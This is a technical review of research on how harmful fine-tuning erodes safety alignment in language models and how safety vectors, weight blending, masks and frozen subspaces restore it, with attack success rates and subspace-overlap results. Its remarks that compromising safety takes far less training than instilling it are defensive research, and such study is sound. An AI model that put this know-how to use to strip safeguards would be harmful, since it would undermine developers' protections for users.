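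| Tool use | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 3.5 → 2.4 |

The best values of m for medical assistance were around 0.5 to 0.6. A halfway blend answered 0.3% of the AdvBench requests, whereas it would have answered about 15% if the attack success rate had changed in proportion to m. Nearly all the refusals therefore returned while about half of the fine-tuning remained. This fits the idea of a safety basin, and the fine-tuned model may have been only slightly outside it.

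The apparent lack of harm to medical performance is less certain. The medical score measures how closely answers resemble reference answers, and fine-tuning had raised it only from 0.52 to 0.57, so some loss of medical skill could go undetected.

Results also varied with the method and the model. Spherical interpolation left the medical model's attack success rates at 5.8% and 24.3%, well above those of the straight-line blend. Blending brought little improvement for Gemma-2B, which had lost little safety. A blend can be less safe than both of its source models, but with Llama-3.1-8B it was safer than both. It answered 0.3% of the AdvBench requests, compared with 2.7% for the parent and 4.2% for the fine-tuned model.

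Blending requires the model's weights from before fine-tuning, and it weakens everything the model has learned since. Adding a safety vector leaves the fine-tuning in place, and the same vector works for many models with the same architecture, but the developer has to find a suitable strength for each one.

### Whether undoing is easier than installing

*RESTA*, *LSSF* and *EnchTable* all obtained their safety vectors by making an aligned model unsafe, which took far less training than aligning it had. *LSSF* states as a general fact that compromising a model's safety is significantly easier than creating it.

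*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) formally defines this idea, calling a model elastic if a simple operation, using far less data than the alignment did, can return its behaviour to within a small distance of what it was before alignment. The paper explains elasticity by treating a language model as a compressor of its training data. Because there is far more pretraining data than alignment data, further training tends to undo the alignment first.

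This definition concerns behaviour, which the paper measures by how well the model compresses particular datasets. It does not require the weights to return to λ = 0, and it does not compare how hard it is to remove safety with how hard it is to restore it.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, made that comparison more directly. They mainly used pretrained models that had learned to follow instructions but had no safety tuning. In one experiment they trained models to give safe answers, then reversed the training with unsafe ones. In another they induced emergent misalignment, then retrained the models on benign answers.

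Safety quickly fell back towards its original level however long the first stage had lasted, and a few steps of benign training removed most of the misalignment. It therefore seems easier to return a model to an earlier state, safe or unsafe, than to move it to a new one.

Huang and colleagues derive a formula for how supervised training changes the probability of a safe reply. In its simplest form, where safe and unsafe replies use different tokens at some point in the text, the change at that point is proportional to

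a(1 − a) · [ −a · Σp² + (1 − a) · Σq² + Σ(p − q)d ].

Here a is the probability that the reply will be safe. For each possible next token, p is its probability among safe replies, q its probability among unsafe replies, and d its probability in the training data. The terms with p² and q² form the "rebound force", which pulls the model away from whichever kind of reply currently dominates. The last term, the "driving force", depends on the data.

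The rebound is stronger when safe replies tend to open with the same token. Suppose 90% of replies are safe and the unsafe ones are spread evenly over five opening tokens, so that Σq² = 0.2. If every safe reply opens with the same token, Σp² = 1 and the rebound inside the brackets is −0.9 + 0.02 = −0.88. If safe replies are spread evenly over four opening tokens, Σp² = 0.25 and the rebound is about −0.21. The driving force is near zero for training data unrelated to safety, so training on such data would initially make the model with one safe opening lose safety about four times as fast as the model with four.

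Experiments matched the direction of this prediction. Models that had learned safety from a fixed refusal template lost it faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training consisted of ordinary instructions. The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models this large, so they describe their results as consistent with the theory. They also restrict the theory to supervised fine-tuning on limited data.

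Reversing a model's training did not remove all of its effects. Huang and colleagues compared models that had received different amounts of safety training and then returned to about their original safety score. When safety training resumed, the models that had previously received more of it became safe again faster. The same effect appeared with emergent misalignment, so a model that seems to have recovered can become misaligned again after very little training. Two models with the same refusal rate can therefore respond quite differently to further fine-tuning.

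Safety tuning is easy to remove, but it is also fairly easy to restore if the model once had it or an aligned parent is available. A developer who has released the weights is still at a disadvantage, because only the people who hold a copy can repair that copy.

### Lost behaviour without a return along the line

RESTA assumes that fine-tuning moves a model backwards along the safety vector. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* that behaviour can revert without this movement.

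They studied the opposite change, in which refusals returned after a weight edit had suppressed them. The edit reduced the average refusal rate of five instruction-tuned models from 90% to 6%. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning brought the rate back up to 61%, even though only about one in a thousand training examples was a refusal. By their measure, this fine-tuning removed 69% of the edit's effect on average, while RLHF on different data removed only 2%.

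To see whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit itself, Glass and colleagues calculated

ρ = (strength after fine-tuning − strength after the edit) / (original strength − strength after the edit),

where "strength" is the size of the component that the edit had reduced in the weights. If the edit lowered it from 10 to 2 and fine-tuning raised it to 2.08, ρ would be 0.01, meaning that fine-tuning had restored 1% of what the edit removed.

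Across all the experiments, including some on answer length, fine-tuning reversed an average of 0.4% of the edit, and no run exceeded 2%. Runs in which more of the behaviour returned did not reverse significantly more of the edit. Fine-tuning changed the weights about three times as much along the edited direction as along random ones, but the pattern of change was almost at right angles to the one that would have undone the edit. Fine-tuning had evidently produced another way of refusing, which the study did not trace.

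Safety tuning may disappear in the same way, with most of Δ still in the weights, but this is an inference. The edit was much narrower than a typical safety vector, and these models had already learned to refuse. But the AsFT measurements are consistent with the inference, since harmful fine-tuning barely moved the weights along Δ.

Researchers could test RESTA's assumption by measuring how far fine-tuning moves a model back along the safety vector:

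c = −(Δ_fine-tuning · Δ_safe) / ‖Δ_safe‖²,

where Δ_fine-tuning is the fine-tuned weights minus the aligned parent's, and the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A value near 0.5 would mean that RESTA's usual step roughly reverses the loss. A value near zero would mean that the vector works by outweighing damage elsewhere in the weights, as in the example with −2 + 4λ − 3t. The right amount to add would then depend on how much the damage had weakened refusals, and c would give no guide to it.

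For the same reason, finding that a model's weights still contain the safety vector would not show that the model still refuses. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting an edited model's behaviour after any further training.

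## Whether the direction is specific to safety

Scaling up or subtracting a weight difference works well only if its direction is specific, meaning that it changes safety and little else. A direction is potent if a short step along it changes behaviour a lot, whether or not the change relates to safety. The hypothetical figures below are for a step of length one.

| Direction | Refusals of harmful requests | Accuracy in mathematics |
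|---|---|---|
| Potent and specific | +20 points | 0 |
| Potent but not specific | +20 points | −15 points |
| Not potent | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |

A test that counts only refusals can't distinguish the first two. Papers on *LSSF* and the other restoration methods therefore also report task scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calls the loss in the last column the alignment tax and defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general test minus the safety-tuned model's. If the direction were perfectly specific to safety, moving along it would produce zero alignment tax at any λ.

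### Projection and overlap

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough search for a direction specific to safety. The researchers looked for a safety subspace, a small set of directions whose combinations account for a model's safety and nothing else.

An example with two weights shows how the researchers' measurements work. Suppose safety tuning moved the weights along (1, 0), and later training changed them by (3, 4). The projection of the later change onto the safety direction is (3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 4). The projection's squared length is 9, and the whole change's is 25, so the projection keeps 36% of what the researchers call the update's energy. They can keep only the projection to see what the safety direction contributes, or only the remainder to see what happens without it.

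To compare two subspaces, they use an overlap score:

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular directions of length one that span each subspace, k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. For two single directions, the score is the squared cosine of the angle between them. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.36. The score ignores sign, so (1, 0) and (−1, 0) score 1. That suits the question, because safety training and harmful training might move the same weights in opposite directions.

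Large subspaces overlap by chance. For two random subspaces of dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space, the expected overlap score is max(k₁, k₂)/d, so two random 1,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space would score about 0.25.

In the real models, Ponkshe and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the change in each weight matrix and kept the largest directions, for two kinds of update. The alignment update is a released instruction-tuned model minus its pretrained version. The safety update comes from their own fine-tuning of the pretrained model on safe answers from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers with safety labels. As controls, they used random directions from the same decomposition or the largest directions of a random matrix.

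### What the top directions amplify

In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned five aligned models from the Llama and Qwen families on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful answers. They then kept only the part of each update that lay in the chosen subspace. They measured usefulness by accuracy on GSM8K, and harmfulness by a judge model's ratings, from 1 (harmless) to 5, of replies to AdvBench requests.

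A quarter of the alignment update's directions kept about a quarter of the energy of both useful and harmful updates, whether those directions were the largest or chosen at random from the same decomposition. Neither kind of update was concentrated in the supposed safety subspace. The effects on behaviour varied more. The table shows the scores before and after the full update, and with a quarter of the alignment update's directions.

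| Model | Accuracy, full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
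| Llama-2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The top directions generally carried more of the effects of both useful and harmful training than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions are potent but not specific to safety, since they amplify both kinds of training.

"Alike" is a little too strong. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter kept 36% of the rise in harmfulness, while random directions kept 10%. For the gain in mathematics, the figures were 40% and 30%. The Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters show the same tendency. Small gaps in accuracy mean little here, though, because the paper reports accuracies of 0.55 in one table and 0.52 in another for the same setting of the next experiment. The scores are stronger evidence that the top quarter is potent than that it is equally potent for both kinds of training.

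### Removing the top directions

The second experiment is closer to what a defender would want to do. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, which made up 20% of the data. They then removed the part of the update along the top directions, hoping to discard the harmful behaviour and keep the mathematical ability.

Removing more directions lowered both harmfulness and accuracy. Removing the top directions lowered harmfulness at a similar rate to removing random ones but reduced accuracy more, so targeting the supposed safety subspace gave a worse trade-off than choosing directions at random.

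Neither general damage nor over-refusal explains the fall in harmfulness in the two smaller Qwen models. Their scores on MMLU, a broad exam, barely moved across all the projections, and they refused only 3–6% of the harmless requests in XSTest. Projecting ten layers of the smallest Qwen model one at a time revealed none where safety changed separately from mathematics.

### Overlap between updates

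The strongest overlap was between the useful and harmful updates. If safety had its own region of the weights, the harmful update should overlap most with the alignment update it undoes, but it did not in any layer of the five models. When Ponkshe and colleagues replaced the alignment update with their own safety update, that update overlapped most with the mathematics update and much less with the harmful one. All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance.

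The way the updates were produced may explain part of the first result. The useful and harmful updates came from short runs that started from the same aligned model and used the same optimiser and learning rate, so they could resemble each other for reasons unrelated to their content. The alignment update, by contrast, covers everything the developer did after pretraining.

A different weakness of the safety update is that the safety tuning behind it hardly worked. The tuning lowered Llama-2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scores 1.74. It lowered Llama-3.2 1B's score from 4.13 to 3.41, compared with 2.80 for the released model. An update that leaves a model this harmful may have mostly taught it to answer questions, which would explain the overlap with mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same patterns when they repeated the weight experiments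 on a Llama-3.2 1B model that they had safety-tuned with DPO, which partly addresses this weakness, but only for one small model.

### Overlap between activations

The last experiment compared activations instead of weights. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models and took the largest directions of each set's activations. The directions from the two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from the mathematics set.

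This is weaker evidence than the weight experiments, because large directions can hide a small but reliable difference. Suppose every harmful prompt produces the activation (10, 1) and every harmless one produces (10, −1). Each set has a single direction, and the two directions have an overlap of 0.96, but the sign of the second number still separates the sets perfectly.

Methods that look for that difference find one. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) subtracts the average activation for compliance from the average for refusal, and compares the result with a direction for reasoning. After a correction for correlations that all activations share, the cosine between the two is consistently negative, with an average magnitude of about 0.13. Improving reasoning therefore reduces safety slightly, but most of the change it makes is in other directions.

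Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along such directions works. They call it local control, since it holds for a particular model at particular layers. They object to the stronger assumption that a model has one stable safety subspace that survives further training and that a developer can edit without affecting anything else.

### Methods that use a safety component

Several defences rely on something like that assumption, with good reported results. In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) start with an aligned model that has lost some of its safety in fine-tuning. They learn a mask with one adjustable number for each weight's fine-tuning change. A value of 0 returns the weight to its aligned value, and a value of 1 keeps the fine-tuned one.

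They tested the method, SOMF, on a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with LoRA for five tasks. For the scores below, GPT-3.5 compared each model's replies to harmful questions with those of the original model before alignment. Higher scores mean safer replies.

| Model | CatQA | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned parent | 76.2 | 52.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 37.2 | 8.4 |
| Random changes dropped | 39.8 | 9.6 |
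| RESTA | 52.1 | 9.1 |
| SOMF, with a 0-or-1 mask | 77.1 | 33.7 |

Task scores changed little after SOMF. The mathematics model's score on GSM8K rose from 10.3% to 10.5%, while the coding model's score fell from 12.8% to 11.7%. Dropping changes at random had little effect, so the choice of which changes to drop matters.

Yi and colleagues trained the mask with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so SOMF is itself a form of safety training, restricted to choosing between two values for each weight. The mask therefore may not have found a safety region that was already there. With a choice to make for every weight, training could probably find masks for many other behaviours too. One result suggests that this training did more than undo the damage from fine-tuning. The model fine-tuned on Chinese instructions scored 86.2 on CatQA after masking, while its aligned parent scored 76.

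*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (Kim, Won and colleagues, 2026) introduces WSR-Tune, a method that protects safety during fine-tuning rather than restoring it afterwards. WSR-Tune records the inputs to each layer as the model processes harmful requests and refusals, and finds the main directions of those inputs. It then rewrites the weights in terms of these directions, freezes the 10% of the new coordinates that matter most for refusals, and trains the rest.

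On Llama-2-7B-chat, ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics gave an average attack success rate of 20.8% across direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak, with an accuracy of 41.2%. Freezing the most safety-relevant 10% of the ordinary weights cut the attack success rate to 9.2% and accuracy to 40.4%. Freezing in the new coordinates cut them to 6.9% and 39.0%. So most of the safety benefit came from choosing which weights to freeze, and the change of coordinates lowered the attack success rate by a further 2.3 points and accuracy by a further 1.4 points.

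Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the frozen part was. It covered 53% of the activation energy on new safety examples and 36% on mathematics problems, a ratio of 1.48. The ratio was 1.12 in ordinary coordinates. They say this does not imply complete separation.

### Whether potency is enough

Freezing works even if the frozen directions strongly affect behaviour in general and aren't specific to safety. Suppose a direction affects both refusals and mathematics. Freezing it protects the refusals and barely hinders fine-tuning, as long as the model can learn the new task through other weights. The developer doesn't have to move the weights along that direction, so its side effects don't appear. WSR-Tune's success is therefore weak evidence that anyone could scale a safety direction safely.

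A restriction that isn't specific to safety can also look effective if nobody measures accuracy on the task. Kim and colleagues tested AsFT, the defence that penalises movement at right angles to the alignment direction, on Llama-3.1-8B. Attack success was 3.4%, compared with 5.8% for ordinary LoRA, but accuracy on MATH was only 5.7%, compared with 25.3%. This supports the suspicion that the penalty mostly stops the model from learning anything, though the penalty did not hurt accuracy on Qwen-2.5-7B.

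The evidence from *LSSF* is harder to explain away because the method adds safety weights to a model instead of keeping weights fixed. The filtered part of its jailbreak-training update raised refusals as much as the full update did, without harming instruction following or reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, was 68% before the update, 20% with the full update and 69% with the filtered part. Randomly dropping some of the full update's changes and scaling up the rest also gave 20%. If the filtered part strongly affected every behaviour, it should have harmed reasoning too.

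*LSSF* takes this as a sign that safety occupies a subspace isolated from general ability. But it does not compare the filtered and unfiltered changes at equal refusal rates, a comparison that would show how much the filter itself contributes. The refusal rate had little room to rise above 98%, so a shorter step along the unfiltered change might have reached the same rate with less damage.

### One direction inside a shared subspace

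*LSSF* and Ponkshe and colleagues can both be right, because a subspace can serve many purposes while a particular direction inside it serves one. Suppose two weights, x and y, determine two outcomes:

refusal = x + y, mathematics = x − y.

A step along (1, 1) changes only refusal, and a step along (1, −1) changes only mathematics. Both directions lie in the same plane, so projecting an update onto that plane keeps its effects on both refusal and mathematics, and removing that component eliminates them. A projection test would therefore indicate complete entanglement, even though refusal and mathematics can be changed separately.

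Ponkshe and colleagues projected onto many directions at once. Even the smallest subspace they tried, 1% of the total, contains about 40 directions for each matrix of Llama-2 7B. Their results show that fine-tuning on mathematics can make good use of these directions. Scaling by λ, however, moves the weights only along Δ, which is one fixed combination of those directions, and the results don't show how that movement affects performance on mathematics.

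This means Δ could still be specific to safety, but it gives no reason to believe it is. Training arrived at the combination by reducing the loss, and nothing in that process favours leaving mathematical ability unchanged unless the data or the penalty does.

### Different weights or different inputs

A weight change can also be specific in the inputs that trigger it, even when it shares its outputs with everything else the model does. Take a layer with two inputs, one active for harmful requests and the other for mathematics, and consider these changes to its weights:

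ΔW_safety = [1 0; 0 0], ΔW_maths = [0 1; 0 0].

The safety and mathematics changes both add to the first output, but the safety change responds only to the first input and the mathematics change only to the second, so neither interferes with the other's task.

The formulas that Ponkshe and colleagues use multiply each update from the left, which compares the outputs it writes to. Two changes that write to the same outputs but respond to unrelated inputs would therefore have an overlap of 1, whereas comparing their inputs would give 0. The strong overlap between the safety and mathematics updates is thus compatible with Jain and colleagues' finding that safety tuning acts mainly on unsafe inputs.

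Some methods build this kind of specificity in. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) penalises a safety edit for any change it makes to the model's response to harmless text:

penalty = ‖X · ΔW‖²,

where the rows of X are activations from harmless text. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) does the reverse, constraining later fine-tuning so that it has no effect on the layer's output for harmful inputs. Both treat safety as a matter of which inputs a change responds to.

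WSR-Tune takes its directions from the layer's inputs. When Kim and colleagues scrambled the output side with a random rotation, attack success rose only from 6.9% to 8.2%. This gives some further support to the idea that the useful information is on the input side, although the gain from the new coordinates was small to begin with, so a loss of 1.3 points isn't negligible.

Specificity by input would be enough to protect general ability during extrapolation, since doubling ΔW_safety in the example has no effect on mathematics. Over-refusal could still grow with λ.

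### How the starting model changes the answer

In the main experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues, both kinds of update start from the pretrained model, so they include the changes from learning to answer questions and are very unlikely to be specific to safety. Their results are a reason for caution about the direction from a pretrained model to a chat model, but weaker evidence about a separate safety stage.

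The direction may differ even between models that share a pretrained parent. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (*You Snooze, You Lose*, 2026) trained pairs of LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B in eight professional domains, such as medicine and law. One adapter in each pair was trained on domain data alone, and the other on the same data with safety examples mixed in. The difference between the two is the change that would make the domain-only adapter safe.

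These differences were nearly unrelated across domains. Their average cosine similarity was 0.028, compared with 0.207 between an unsafe adapter and its own safe version. Arazzi and colleagues conclude that no single direction can repair every adapter.

The effect on activations was much more consistent. The researchers trained a network to convert unsafe adapters into safe ones, then measured how far a converted adapter moved the model's activations along one fixed refusal direction. The activations moved by 36.7 on harmful prompts, 17.1 on the same prompts with their words in reverse order, and 6.1 on harmless questions from the domain. A general increase in caution would have moved them by similar amounts on all three.

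Very different weight changes can have the same effect on activations, because a change ΔW adds ΔW · a to the output for an input a. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper et al., 2026) works out this correspondence for small changes to a transformer's MLP layers. In the two-input example, ΔW_safety and ΔW_maths have a cosine similarity of zero when compared as lists of weights, but both push the output in the same direction. If a medical adapter and a legal one represent harmful requests differently, they may need different corrections to produce the same refusal.

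A cosine of 0.028 may also understate what the domains share. Separate training runs differ by chance, and Ramé and colleagues found that even runs with the same objective produced task vectors almost at right angles. If each difference is a common safety component plus independent noise, a cosine of 0.028 means that the common component accounts for 2.8% of the squared length. Averaging the eight differences would raise that share to about 19%. Training each pair again with a different random seed would show how much of the mismatch comes from the domain rather than chance.

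### An experiment that could separate them

None of these studies scales both a safety update and a comparable non-safety update while measuring both outcomes. Such an experiment could train two copies of one instruction-tuned checkpoint, one to refuse harmful requests in varied wording and the other to give better answers to harmless requests. Both would use the same training method, number of steps and typical answer length. Researchers would then rescale the two updates to equal norm, include a random update of the same norm as a control, and test all three at several values of λ.

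| Update scaled up | If the directions are specific | If they are only potent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | refusals of harmful requests change, general ability doesn't | both change |
| Helpfulness | general ability changes, refusals don't | both change |
| Random | little changes | little changes |

A second comparison should match the updates by how far they shift output probabilities on ordinary text, measured in KL divergence, because equal norm alone would not make the comparison fair. Shiromani found that some updates change a model's outputs thousands of times as much as random updates of the same norm, so a helpfulness update might look specific only because it was weak.

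The safety tuning would have to succeed, which the safety update in the overlap experiment did not, but still leave enough successful jailbreaks for an improvement to be visible. The tests should cover over-refusal as well as general ability. Repeating the procedure from the pretrained model would then show how much of the specificity depends on where Δ starts.
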